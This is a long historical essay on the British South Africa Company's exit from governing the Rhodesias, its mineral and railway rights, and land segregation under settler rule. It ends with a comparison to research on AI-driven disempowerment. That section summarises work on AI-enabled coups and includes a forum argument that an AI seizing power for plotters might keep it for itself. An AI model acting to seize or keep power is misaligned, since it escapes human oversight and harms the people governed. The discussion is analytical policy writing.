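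Ormsby-Gore argued that the price Britain paid was right because the Company's share price had not changed. The shares would have risen, he said, if Britain had paid too much, and fallen if it had paid too little. But share prices respond to surprises, and Rönnbäck and Broberg found that financial commentators considered the terms much what the market had expected. An unfair settlement would also have left the share price unchanged if investors had expected it.

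### Minerals, railways and land

The agreement ended the Company's government but did not dissolve the Company, which kept its mineral rights in Southern and Northern Rhodesia, its railway interests and its other commercial property. *Europe and Africa* lists 4 million acres in Southern Rhodesia and 2.5 million in the north-east of Northern Rhodesia, along with town plots, irrigation works and livestock. Some of the land was ranching land the Company had set aside for itself while it governed the country.

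The Company also kept the right to half the net revenue, for forty years, from about 76 million acres of unalienated land in North-Western Rhodesia, which Britain now controlled. By the early 1930s the government had chosen a site near Lusaka, inside this area, for Northern Rhodesia's new capital. Hansard's *North Western Rhodesia Land Sales* records an MP's complaint that public spending would raise the value of the land and that the Company would profit without having contributed directly. The Colonial Secretary replied that the 1923 agreement entitled the Company to its share. A later Order in Council, printed in The London Gazette, also confirmed every registered grant of land the Company had made in Northern Rhodesia before April 1924.

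The Company sold its Southern Rhodesian mineral rights first. The settler government bought them in 1933 for £2 million (Hansard, 1933), as much as the colony had paid for the land and public buildings together. The purchase ended the Company's ownership of the minerals under the farmers' land, ten years after self-government began.

The railways took longer. Wedgwood had criticised a clause in the 1923 agreement that stopped the government from helping to build lines that competed with existing ones. He feared it would prevent Northern Rhodesia from building a shorter route to the sea, through Angola or to the mouth of the Zambezi. Ormsby-Gore said it would not, but Wedgwood warned that the Company's shareholders would read the clause "with the eyes of a lawyer".

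In 1947 the Southern Rhodesian government bought the Rhodesia Railways Trust, through which the Company controlled the main railway company. Zim Field Guide's *Development of the Rhodesia Railways* gives the price as £3.15 million. The government borrowed £30 million and spent £24 million of it on the purchase and on paying off the railways' existing debentures (long-term loans), so most of the money went to the railways' lenders. The purchase also gave Southern Rhodesia control of lines that Northern Rhodesia depended on, and Hansard (1947) records an MP asking how the government would protect railway users there.

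### The copper under Northern Rhodesia

The Company's most valuable possession turned out to be the minerals of Northern Rhodesia, including its copper. In the debate of July 1923 Wedgwood called the clause that granted them "rather vague" and asked what they were worth. Investors do not seem to have thought they were worth much. The Spectator's *Financial Notes* (1923) put the shares at 13s. that month, which valued the whole Company at about £5.7 million. That was less than the cash and investments the Company's secretary expected it to have once Britain had paid, which came to just over £7 million. Debts may account for some of the gap.

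In 1925 the Company told shareholders about new developments in what became the Copperbelt, including the N'Changa mine. When large-scale mining began there in the late 1920s and 1930s, the Company collected royalties on the copper that other firms dug up.

The Company's title to mineral rights in Northern Rhodesia was weak. The African Economic History Network's *Regulatory capture in the British Empire*, a summary of research by Klas Rönnbäck and K. H. Ngoma, explains that the Company relied partly on a concession from Lewanika, king of the Lozi in the west of the territory. The concession extended to parts of the Copperbelt that he did not rule. British officials came to understand this and privately called the Company's claims "dubious", but they helped legitimise them.

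Rönnbäck and Ngoma give two main reasons for this. Cancelling the rights would have exposed Britain's part in what was effectively a land grab, with consequences for colonial rule elsewhere. It would also have threatened multinational firms that had invested heavily in mines on the assumption that the Company could grant them valid rights. Each new mine strengthened the second reason, so Britain's 1923 recognition of the rights became harder to withdraw as the rights became more valuable. The historian Peter Slinn had argued instead that the British government did not appreciate what the rights were worth. That may well be true of 1923, before the copper boom, but Rönnbäck and Ngoma's evidence makes it hard to believe of the following decades.

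In 1949 Britain, the Company and the government of Northern Rhodesia agreed that the Company's mineral rights would end in 1986. Hansard (1949) records the Colonial Secretary, Arthur Creech Jones, denying newspaper reports that the minerals would be exhausted by then. UK Parliament's *Northern Rhodesia Minerals Rights Agreement* dates the signing to 14 September 1950.

On 23 October 1964, as Northern Rhodesia was becoming independent as Zambia, the Company surrendered its claims to future royalties, which would have run until 1986, for £4 million. Britain and Zambia each paid half, according to Rhodesian Study Circle's *Northern Rhodesia*. The total was little more than the cash the Company had received in 1923, when the pound bought much more. The Company had already collected royalties for about four decades.

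### What shareholders received

Shareholders benefited from the settlement almost at once. The Company used £2,192,000, more than half of Britain's payment, to reduce its capital by a quarter, from £8,768,000 to £6,576,000. Shareholders received 5s. on every £1 share, which was well over a third of the purchase price for those who had bought at 13s. in July 1923 and about 3 per cent for those who had paid £8 in 1895.

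In June 1924 the Company declared a small dividend, its first. *Europe and Africa* traces it to a credit balance of £1,012,000 that the Company had built up by 30 September 1923, the day before Britain paid, so the money did not come from the settlement. Over the previous eighteen months the Company's revenue had exceeded its expenses by £307,000. It could distribute some of its money because it no longer had to keep it back for a government's deficits.

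The Company's share price doubled in the year after its rule ended. Rönnbäck and Broberg calculate that the Company then produced a very high real return for more than forty years, until it left the London Stock Exchange. Mining royalties and railway dividends were already growing when it stopped governing, so the settlement does not fully explain these returns. But the Company could now keep the income from its property without paying for police, courts and schools.

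By 1936 the Company's board included the mining magnate Sir Ernest Oppenheimer, and it had an office in Ndola, on the Copperbelt. It still described itself as incorporated by royal charter. The Company's sixpenny souvenir for an exhibition in Johannesburg, *The Story of Rhodesia Told in a Series of Historical Pictures* (1936), contains a friendly history of its work by Ethel Tawse Jollie, who had organised the campaign to remove it from government. The Company's president told readers that she was impartial.

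### Beaten or bought out?

Lee, in *The origins of the Rhodesian Responsible Government Movement*, calls self-government a great achievement that the settlers won despite opposition from the Colonial Office, the Company and the South African government. Rönnbäck and Broberg think she and most later historians missed how far the Company's interests had changed. In their account, the directors came to "accept, and even embrace" the end of Company rule after losing the land case. Two older historians had noticed part of this change. J. D. Fage argued that the Company became inclined to give up governing Southern Rhodesia, and Lewis Gann made the same argument about the north.

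Rönnbäck and Broberg are right that the Company was no longer fighting to stay, as its directors had said publicly since 1919. But Lee's description of it as an opponent still fits the referendum, in which the directors backed joining the Union of South Africa and lost. They then sued over how Britain proposed to pay them. The directors had wanted to leave on the Union's terms, and they accepted responsible government because the voters' rejection of the Union left them no alternative.

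The settlers also did much to change the Company's interests, because their challenge led to the land case. Without that case, the directors might have continued to believe that governing at a loss would eventually pay. Rönnbäck and Broberg's account of the Company's change of mind begins with its defeat in the case, an outcome the settlers had worked for.

The later copper profits are weak evidence that the Company outwitted anyone. Rönnbäck and Broberg say the settlement proved far more valuable than the Company's managers seem to have expected. The directors deserve some credit for keeping the right asset, since they bargained hard for secure mineral rights, but in July 1923 they thought they had made the best of a poor offer.

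The evidence for the directors' thinking is also incomplete. German bombing destroyed most of the Company's archive in the Second World War, and Rönnbäck and Broberg rely largely on the papers of one director, Philip Lyttelton Gell. They acknowledge that someone may have removed important documents before the collection became public. Gell sat on the board throughout these years and received letters from Chaplin and the other directors, so his papers are a good guide to what the board discussed in London. They are likely to be less complete on what the Company's managers and allies did in Rhodesia to influence the vote, and those activities are the strongest grounds for calling the Company an opponent.

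## The settler government and the African majority, 1918–1931

Africans also sent requests to London while the Company and the settlers were bargaining with it. Nyamanda, Lobengula's eldest son, led a movement in Matabeleland that petitioned the British government for a home for the Ndebele and the protection of the Crown. The Crown was the obvious body to ask because the 1918 judgment had made it the owner of the unalienated land. Revision.co.zw's *ZIMSEC O Level History Notes*, a guide for Zimbabwean schools, mentions a similar movement in Mashonaland under Matthew Zvimba. According to the guide, Britain ignored both movements and concentrated on ending Company rule.

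In 1921 Lobengula's sons and other relatives, with some headmen, presented an address to the High Commissioner, Prince Arthur of Connaught. He had heard that some of them wanted a son of the late king to live among them and take their grievances to the Administrator. He refused, saying that the government's rule "cannot be a divided one", as if they had asked for a king rather than the spokesman he had described. When an MP asked in June 1922 whether the Ndebele could have Lobengula's young grandson as their chief, Churchill replied only by quoting the Prince's speech (Hansard, 1922).

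The historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, quoted in a column on Bulawayo24, says that Nyamanda went to Britain as a prince and chief, not as a king. Nyamanda wanted the cattle that the Company had confiscated from his father, Lobengula, but the family's claim to cattle set it against ordinary Ndebele. *The end of the Ndebele Royal Family* describes how relatives seized animals from peasants after two of Lobengula's grandsons, Albert and Rhodes, arrived in 1926. The High Court convicted Rhodes of extortion in March 1932.

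The Bantu Vigilance Society's petition of August 1921, on the franchise and Native Councils, probably came too late to affect the draft constitution. A footnote in Lee's article shows that the Resident Commissioner forwarded it to the High Commissioner on 22 December, the day Churchill sent out the draft. Candidates also had little reason to take up its requests, because Africans had so few votes.

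Some Africans put pressure on employers by stopping work. Yoshikuni's *Strike Action and Self-Help Associations* records several such stoppages in the main towns and on the railways between 1918 and 1921.

British churches also took up the land question. In March 1920 an MP passed on a complaint from the Free Church Council of Burslem, an English pottery town, about a recent cut in the African reserves. The council alleged that all three men who had recommended the cut were past or present Company officials, and that their chairman had been entitled to land under a secret agreement with Jameson. Amery replied that a parliamentary paper set out the facts and that he saw "no case for further enquiry". He had referred another church body to the same paper in February (Hansard, 1920). The paper contained the Colonial Office's correspondence with the Aborigines' Protection Society, which had been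 asking for an inquiry since 1918.

### The Society's bargain with the settlers

The Society had strong support in Britain by then. Forty-five MPs signed its appeal to the Prime Minister in January 1920, and free churches across the country sent petitions. The government still approved the cut in the reserves that year. According to Whitehead, John Harris, the Society's secretary, then decided he might get more from the settlers than from the Colonial Office.

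Under the supplemental charter, the settlers had to show that they were fit for self-government financially and "in other respects", which included how they would treat Africans. On 11 June 1920 Harris wrote to Howard Moffat, a settler politician and the son of a missionary, proposing that the Society tell the British public it had nothing to fear from Moffat and his colleagues. In return he wanted adequate land for Africans, British control over laws affecting them, and no loss of their right to vote.

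The Society wrote to Milner in July in support of responsible government. When the settlers' delegates came to London in October 1921, Harris introduced them to the Society's political contacts. Coghlan apparently agreed that Africans should have land set aside for them and still be free to buy elsewhere. But he insisted that no European should have to move, and that Africans claiming land must prove they had used it for at least twenty years.

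Harris was negotiating for people he had hardly been able to consult. The Company had kept him away from Africans in 1914, and since then the Society had heard from them mainly about individual grievances. Its two missionary allies in the colony, Arthur Shearly Cripps and John White, doubted that the settlers would keep their side of the bargain. "The voice of the native people will never be heard," White wrote on 9 October 1923, eight days after the new government took office.

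### Coghlan changes his allies

Coghlan became the colony's first premier. White workers and farmers had given his party its victory in 1920, but Lee finds that Coghlan liked neither group. His party, soon renamed the Rhodesian Party, replaced these supporters with the opponents it had just defeated.

Coghlan was cautious at first, writing in November 1922 that he would not give up Labour's support until the Unionists had shown "by their deeds as well as professions" that they had dropped the idea of joining South Africa. But he refused to consider Stewart, a Labour leader, for the cabinet. When a mining company would not let its manager, Theo Haddon, stand for election, Coghlan complained that the party might have to accept "other men, however good, such as labourites". The two parties then quarrelled over which seats each should contest, and by February 1924 he called an alliance "utterly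 impossible".

The Unionists were changing their plans as well. J. G. McDonald had wanted to keep their organisation going and undermine the new government, but Malcolm, the Company director, advised against it. In July 1923 McDonald told mining and land companies that the new aim was to elect as many "sound thinking men" as possible, whatever their party. Several men of the kind he had in mind won seats in 1924:

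- C. F. Birney, the general manager of the Rhodesia Railways, for the Rhodesian Party;
- A. R. Thomson of Wankie Colliery, W. M. Longden and Godfrey Huggins, all former Unionists, for the same party;
- Sir Percy Fynn, once the Company's treasurer, also for the Rhodesian Party;
- Sir Ernest Montagu, a former Company official, as an Independent.

Percy Inskipp, a Company director who had managed its commercial business in Rhodesia, joined them for the Rhodesian Party after a by-election later that year.

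Labour stood alone and won 14.7 per cent of the vote but none of the 30 seats. A proportional share would have been about four. Lee attributes the defeat to the popularity of the party that had won self-government, settlers' wish for unity, and the decline of the trade unions. The new government rarely showed farmers much sympathy, and John McChlery was disappointed that it did not amend the Gold Belt title, the restrictive land title that had helped to start the movement against the Company.

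Lee concludes that responsible government did not become the destructive "poor man's" government its opponents had feared, and that it continued many of the Company's traditions. Her evidence is strongest on who held office and on the farmers' old grievance. She says less about what the departments did after 1924. Some continuity was likely under any party, because the Company still owned the minerals and the colony still needed revenue from mining.

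Discontented settlers could at least vote against Coghlan's Rhodesian Party. Coghlan died in 1927, and Moffat succeeded him as premier. In 1928, farmers, civil servants and traders who had expected more from self-government helped the new Progressive Party win 30 per cent of the vote. The Rhodesian Party did not survive the election of 1933.

### Smaller and more distant reserves

Land was the main issue between this government and the African majority, and the reserves had been shrinking before it took office. The first two, Gwaai and Shangani, dated from 1894, and Colonial Relic's *The Land Tenure Act, 1969, and the Land Apportionment Act, 1930* puts the reserves' total area at about 20 million acres by 1902. For years these boundaries mattered little, and as late as 1914 nearly half of all Africans lived outside the reserves, as tenants on white farms or on unalienated land.

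A commission under Robert Coryndon reviewed the reserves from 1914 and recommended cutting them. Whitehead puts the reduction at almost a million acres, while MacKenzie, in *Chartered Africans*, puts it at more than a million after exchanges of land. MacKenzie thinks the exchanges did more harm than the loss of area because they left the reserves poorer and further from markets and railways. The commission also proposed taking a 12-mile-wide strip from the Sabi Reserve for a railway. Officials began evicting people from the land to be removed from the reserves before Britain gave the cuts legal force in 1920.

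The Colonial Office had pressed the Company to hold this review because it wanted a final settlement that would protect Africans as settler power grew. MacKenzie argues that officials did not see how much easier compact, distant reserves would make segregation. Some officials also had little sympathy with African claims. Sir Henry Lambert, who later had doubts about settler self-government, rejected the idea that an African had "an inalienable right to vegetate in reserves".

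Africans were meanwhile moving to the reserves because landlords' rents and the Company's charges had become too high. As the reserves filled up, families had less land to grow a surplus on, and grain and cattle prices fell after the war. More men had to work for wages, and the labour shortage that farmers had complained of for years became a surplus. Palmer (1977), in *The Agricultural History of Rhodesia*, dates the economic triumph of European agriculture to 1915–25 and its political triumph to 1926–36. On that dating, white farmers already had the advantage in the market when they obtained a law to divide the land.

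The end of Company rule also changed what settlers wanted. They had seen the Company as their chief rival for land, but increasingly saw Africans that way, and many favoured segregation as the answer.

### Africans before the Carter commission

Africans' right to buy land anywhere was an obstacle to segregation. According to Hansard (1927), Churchill had said in December 1921 that Britain would consider changing that right only if a "full and impartial inquiry" under responsible government showed the need. The settler government appointed the inquiry in 1925 under Sir Morris Carter, a former Chief Justice of Tanganyika.

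The African nationalist party ZAPU later claimed both that Africans "were not consulted" and that those interviewed had rejected the idea. Only the second claim is close to the evidence. Thornton's *The Struggle for Profit and Participation by an Emerging African Petty-Bourgeoisie* quotes several African landowners from around Bulawayo who gave evidence. He counts eight owners there alone. The Chief Native Commissioner had reportedly given the same number for the whole colony in 1922, so the official figure was probably too low.

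One of them, the Reverend M. D. Makgatho, had come to Rhodesia in 1890. In 1904 he and David Mogale paid £436 for 89 acres at Riverside, six and a half miles from Bulawayo, where they sold maize and vegetables. He accepted that reserved land might help poorer Africans but feared that the government would put it "too far away". His neighbour Maya, who made up to £100 a year from vegetables, saw no need for separate areas because he had already bought land. Both men hired African labourers and wanted to go on competing with white farmers.

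Thomas Mazinyane stood to lose his only secure home near Bulawayo, a plot he had bought in 1916. He was a chief messenger on the railway, earned £8 a month and had worked in the country for 27 years, but the authorities regarded every African in the town as a temporary visitor. He reminded the commissioners that the draft constitution let an African acquire land on the same conditions as anyone else, and asked, "How is that going to stand, Sir?"

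These witnesses were unusually prosperous, and most of the owners around Bulawayo had come from South Africa. Their evidence shows that Africans who had used the right to buy land wanted to keep it, but reveals little about what families in crowded reserves wanted.

### The division of the land

Carter's commission recommended abolishing that right. The table adds the commission's proposals, as Whitehead reports them, to the land each group already had. The figure for the existing reserves comes from a 1926 speech in the House of Lords.

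| Land | Already held (million acres) | Proposed addition (million acres) | Total (million acres) | Share of the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 31 | 17.5 | 48.5 | 50 per cent |
| African | 21 | 7 | 28 | 29 per cent |
| Neutral, open to buyers of either race | – | 1 | 1 | 1 per cent |
| Left unassigned | – | – | 19 | 20 per cent |

The assembly rejected the neutral area and put the other proposals into the Land Apportionment Act of 1930. Revision.co.zw gives the final shares of land as 51 per cent for white people and about 30 per cent for Africans, close to the commission's plan.

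The plan gave about 1,440 acres for each European and 33 for each African, based on the 1921 census, which put Africans at about 96 per cent of the population. The white population grew during the 1920s, so the European figure is too high for 1930, but even the larger white population of 1946 would have had nearly 590 acres a head. Acreage also understates the difference, because the African areas were generally less productive.

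Supporters of the Act could say that it gave Africans seven million acres in exchange for the right to buy land elsewhere, which very few had been able to use. The Aborigines' Protection Society itself believed that Africans could not buy enough land in open competition, and wanted areas reserved for African buyers. Harris and White had privately discussed the right to buy elsewhere as something they could trade for enough reserved land.

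The Society thought seven million acres was too little and called the division "monstrously" disproportionate, since Europeans would get two and a half times as much of the new land. Africans would have to buy the seven million acres as individual plots, although most held land communally and few had any capital. The Society also wanted the 19 million unassigned acres kept for Africans, but Whitehead describes most of that land as uninhabitable.

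MacKenzie says that the humanitarians supported Carter's findings and the Act. Whitehead's account, which draws on the Society's own papers, is more convincing. The Society had accepted some segregation by 1920 but opposed this version to the end. Cripps called it "a second rate scheme", though by 1929 he and White had decided it was perhaps better than nothing.

### What the British veto was worth

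Britain had kept its reserved powers for laws like the Act, which restricted Africans by race and removed a right that the constitution expressly gave them. Lord Passfield, the Labour Colonial Secretary, approved it, and it came into force in 1931. Whitehead mentions no law that Britain refused between 1923 and 1930, and she gives three reasons why it approved this one. Officials feared that delay would bring a settlement even less favourable to Africans. They knew they could not enforce their own views without the settler government's agreement. And Moffat, to whom Harris had offered his help ten years earlier, threatened to resign if the measure failed.

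Still, British oversight arguably restrained the settlers. They could not abolish Africans' right to buy land on their own. They first had to hold an inquiry, which heard African witnesses, and to offer some land in exchange. A list of refused laws would also omit any bill that ministers softened or dropped because they expected an objection. Whitehead concludes that the British guarantees proved ineffective "to some extent", which leaves room for some effect.

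MacKenzie is less generous, finding settler rule "rather less amenable" to Colonial Office control than the Company had been. Britain had been able to refuse the Company a higher tax on Africans, for example, with little political difficulty. Refusing an elected premier who was ready to resign could have left Britain without a government to work with in the colony. The Society also found it harder to influence events once it could no longer attack an unpopular company in Parliament.

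Company rule had not reliably protected Africans either. The reserves lost land under the Company, with British approval. Even before the settlers took over, Colonial Office officials had argued for supporting the elected members in any conflict with the Company, to avoid bad relations with them after the charter ended. The transfer of 1923 left most of Britain's legal powers in place but made them much harder to use. For Africans without votes, those powers were the main outside check on the settlers.

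Northern Rhodesia, where British officials had replaced the Company, is a rough comparison. When politicians from the two territories discussed a merger in 1936, Southern Rhodesia's Labour members blocked it because they wanted to keep their strict job reservation and segregation, which Britain would not allow in the north. The north also had far fewer white settlers to demand these policies, so British control was not the only difference.

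In June 1930, the year before the Act took effect, Passfield had declared that African interests must come first in Britain's East African territories and had ruled out self-government by the white minorities of Kenya and Northern Rhodesia. The Society now urged Britain not to grant responsible government anywhere else until it had secured adequate safeguards for Africans. Cripps and White began working with African organisations instead, including the Industrial and Commercial Union and the Rhodesian Bantu Voters' Association.

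## What the settlers' leverage depended on, and a ruler that needs no residents

Settlers and Africans both paid the Company's taxes and did work it depended on, but only the settlers could force it to give up legislative seats and to defend its title to the land in court. Part of the settlers' power came from the Company's need for them as buyers, taxpayers and workers. The rest came from laws the Company could not change and a British government that could overrule it.

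### Where the settlers' power came from

The Company needed settlers most as buyers of land. In 1906 C. D. Wise, its land settlement expert, advised it to sell farms cheaply to the first settlers but hold back alternate blocks until prices had risen. Machingaidze calls this perhaps the most important of Wise's recommendations that the directors adopted. The first farmers' success would raise the price of the blocks held back, so the Company had good reason to keep them in business. It offered newcomers help with the sea passage and free rail travel, and later built bacon factories and creameries to give them a market. Machingaidze argues that settlers had more influence over labour policy and the budget than their number of elected seats suggests, because it was in the Company's interest to have as much of their support as possible.

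Taxes gave the settlers less power, because the elected members could block spending but could not easily cut off the revenue. The employers who refused to pay the labour tax in 1912 had more success, since the Company could hardly prosecute so many people while it was trying to attract more. Skilled white workers could have stopped the mines and railways, but the movement for self-government relied on petitions and elections, so these workers mattered to it mainly as voters.

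Settler volunteers also saved the Company money by replacing most of its paid police. But the volunteers could not defeat the risings of 1896 without imperial troops, so the settlers depended on Britain for defence.

The settlers had the vote because Britain had put elected seats into the Order in Council of 1898. The Company did not need anyone's vote to sell land or collect a hut tax, but it later offered more seats when it wanted the settlers' support. It could not take power back as easily, because Britain could refuse, as Harcourt did over control of spending.

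The settlers depended on Britain even more for access to the courts. The elected members got their ruling on the land only because British ministers chose to refer the question to the judges.

The order of events suggests that the settlers' leverage came more from their legal and political power than from the Company's need for them. In July 1918 the land ruling ended the Company's prospect of profiting from higher land prices, which had been its main reason for keeping settlers content. If their leverage had rested mostly on that need, it should have declined. Instead they won an election in 1920, a draft constitution in 1921 and the referendum in 1922. They had votes and could negotiate with ministers in London, while the Company wanted to leave and would have preferred South Africa to take over.

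British ministers, however, needed someone to pay for governing Southern Rhodesia, and the settlers offered to take on costs that neither the Company nor the British government wanted to bear. If the territory's government had cost almost nothing to run, Churchill would have had less reason to hand it to so few settlers.

### African labour and the cost of refusing

Being needed was not enough to give a group political power. The colony depended more on Africans than on settlers, yet almost no Africans could vote. Africans did most of the manual work on the mines and white farms, and they paid a large share of the taxes. According to Machingaidze, the mines also relied largely on African farmers for food during roughly the first 25 years of Company rule.

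Workers gain from being needed only if they can refuse to work, and the Company made refusing difficult. Machingaidze lists taxes, pass laws, compulsory labour and the rules for tenants on white farms, and thinks historians have given too little weight to this compulsion when explaining how white farming grew. Other laws and practices kept African farmers from competing with white ones, which made it harder for Africans to live by selling crops. In 1918 Herbert Taylor, the Chief Native Commissioner, said that Africans should be trained less as competitors than as "a useful auxiliary" to the country's progress. Officials knew how much the economy needed African workers and treated this as a reason to control them.

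Africans still refused contracts with landowners where they could. In 1907 the official in charge of African administration in Matabeleland reported that many would rather move to the reserves than sign one. By 1916, however, the Private Locations Ordinance had produced 1,100 registered tenant settlements on farms, and the Chief Native Commissioner thought it had improved the labour supply.

White employers' votes made Africans' position worse. Because employers sat in the Legislative Council and their workers did not, a shortage of labour led to demands for more compulsion as well as offers of higher wages. The settlers could win concessions from the Company because it needed them and British law protected their right to oppose it. Africans had no comparable protection, so the need for their labour gave the government a reason to use force.

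### Why the Company left Northern Rhodesia

The Company also gave up governing Northern Rhodesia, although it faced far fewer settlers there. In February 1922 the territory's voters rejected a merger with Southern Rhodesia by 1,417 to 310. Chaplin, who administered both territories for the Company, had supported the merger. Most voters wanted the north to become a Crown colony with its own legislature, and in July 1923 their Advisory Council asked for this. A British governor took office in April 1924, and the territory held its first legislative elections in 1926.

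These settlers' bargaining power probably does not explain why they got roughly what they had asked for. According to *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*, the Company had come to see its charter as a burden, and the 1923 settlement freed it from the north's costs and secured its mineral rights.

The comparison is imperfect because the Company gave up the north as part of the settlement that followed the southern settlers' victory. Without that victory, it might have stayed longer in both territories. Still, the northern case shows that a ruling company may leave even when residents have little power to force it out, if governing costs too much and another government will protect its property.

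### If machines did the work

Suppose the Company had owned machines that could mine, farm, police the country and keep its accounts. It would not have needed settlers to make its land valuable, and it would have had no reason to force Africans to work. But residents would have had less power over it, and it would have had little reason to let them stay on land it could use. The machines would also have made government cheaper, removing much of the expense that persuaded the directors to leave.

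Several works published in 2025 discuss whether artificial intelligence (AI) could put modern governments and companies in this position. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people: people produce taxes and profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI did most of the work, the economic reason would disappear. They compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and gain little by educating citizens whose work they do not tax. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because a state still needs people to manage oil income and serve in its army, and oil eventually runs out.

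Resource income does not fully determine a ruler's behavior, as Drago and Laine's own examples show. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had slightly more than $8,000 a head in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers choose policies according to the threats they see to their survival. If they are right, a ruler with no economic use for people may still provide for them out of fear, but AI that could police a country might remove that fear too.

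Southern Rhodesia complicates the economic half of Drago and Laine's argument. The Company depended on African taxes, but it spent only a fraction of them on its Native Department. A government that relies on people's work has a reason to keep them working, but whether it also gives them schools and votes depends partly on whether forcing them to work costs less.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader process. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people control them directly, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot function without people. As AI replaced human labour and thinking, people would lose both kinds of influence. This would happen because firms and governments kept choosing machines that did better than people, and it would not require a plot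 or an AI system that wanted power.

The distinction Kulveit and colleagues draw resembles the one between the settlers' votes and the Company's need for settlers. The votes remained effective after 1918, when that need had fallen, but the settlers had to rely on them for only about four years, and Britain supported the result. Kulveit and colleagues consider a much longer period, in which the government that upholds the vote might not need the voters either.

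*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a deliberate seizure of power by a small group. Someone planning a coup normally needs soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to take part. AI systems that obeyed only the plotters could do those jobs instead. One reader of the report objected on the forum LessWrong that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. The AI might then keep the power for itself. This is a good reason for plotters to hesitate, but residents would be no better off if the AI betrayed the plotters.

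How far AI has already replaced workers is harder to establish. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Jedlička points to strikes and union bargaining over AI, including in the creative industries. But he notes that companies blamed for replacing workers with AI may have laid them off for other reasons, such as bad business decisions, and he judges the protests too small to stop AI from spreading. The protests show that many workers fear replacement, but they don't measure how many employers can manage without workers. For governments, Drago and Laine suggest watching where revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. The 2022 figure is too old to show what AI has done since.

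### Would people lose power, and could they resist?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people might stop earning wages but doubts that everyone would lose power. Some people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned money for themselves, governments could tax it and give the proceeds to people. The reply therefore expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials. It estimates that a future in which AI reliably does what its operators want but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

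That may be true of humanity as a whole, but it is little help to people who own nothing. The Company always belonged to human shareholders, but that did not help a Shona family whose land it claimed. The reply's position on residents' bargaining power is largely the same as Drago and Laine's.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual change would leave time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. African landowners in Southern Rhodesia had years to object before the Land Apportionment Act, but too few votes to stop it.

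Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. He reads each of their feedback loops as making matters worse, as if people would not organise against their own decline. He cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks people whose jobs are threatened by AI may be better able to organise because they are often highly skilled. He also expects countries to follow different paths, and suggests that the European Union's social protection could help it absorb job losses.

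Jedlička is right that people rarely accept such changes quietly, but the Rhodesian cases show how much the result depends on what protesters can withhold. The employers' tax revolt succeeded because the Company needed them, while the risings of 1896 ended with imperial troops defeating the rebels and the settlers gaining new seats. Jedlička himself says that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI would help security forces contain a revolt. If AI did help them, people would need to resist while the government still relied on human police and soldiers, some of whom might refuse orders.

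### Who would collect the money

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic about governments. If AI lowers costs and enlarges the economy, governments can collect more tax without raising rates and spend more on public goods. This is a reasonable account of what a government could afford, but it does not explain why a government that no longer needed its citizens would spend the money on them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea used similar incomes very differently.

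A government might also struggle to collect the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which the lasting profit from AI is licence fees paid to foreign owners. In the model, taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing largely miss these fees, and only a levy at the source of the payments, such as a tax on digital services, reaches them. Northern Rhodesia's copper royalties likewise went to a company based in London.

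*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favours taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that AI systems process. This is one of the taxes that Wossnig finds inadequate. The paper argues that governments should act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is hard to reconcile with Oman's record, but its argument about timing does not depend on Oman. Citizens have a better chance of winning a share of the income while the government still needs their work.

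### What might replace being needed

Legal rights are the most obvious substitute for this leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The Company's defeat in the land case gives this some support. The Company lost its most valuable claim and accepted the ruling because the Crown had granted its authority to govern and could revoke it.

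But to use a right, people need money, evidence and someone strong enough to enforce it. Africans were short of money and evidence in the land case, and their right to buy land wherever they chose lasted only until the settlers' assembly abolished it with Britain's approval. The assembly could also change the rules on who could vote, and the vote is weak protection if people who benefit from excluding others can decide who gets it.

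*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies and government by people drawn by lot, which would give people a say whether or not anyone needed their labour. These bodies would still need real power over money and officials, which the Legislative Council of 1898 lacked. Drago and Laine also want more democratic institutions, but doubt that these would survive on their own once the incentives behind them had changed. They therefore want to develop AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

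Besides labour, people might have information to sell. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that they pool it and bargain over it together, since AI operators have more reason to negotiate with a large group than with one person. This could work much as the employers' refusal did in 1912, and like that refusal, it would lose its power once the operators could get what they needed elsewhere.

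Ownership would be more durable, since a shareholder can receive income without working. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on this argument. David Duvenaud, who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit, is less confident. In an interview published by Wilbin, he points out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. People who own today's assets could likewise miss out if the profits go to the owners of something new.

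Governments and courts also decide which claims count as property. In 1918 the judges dismissed African claims to own the land, while British officials upheld the Company's northern mineral rights even though they privately doubted some of them. Shares in the Company were comparatively safe because nobody governing in Salisbury could cancel them, but shareholders waited more than thirty years for a dividend. If residents were to live on shares in AI companies, they would need courts that the companies could not control and a way to make the companies pay out their profits.

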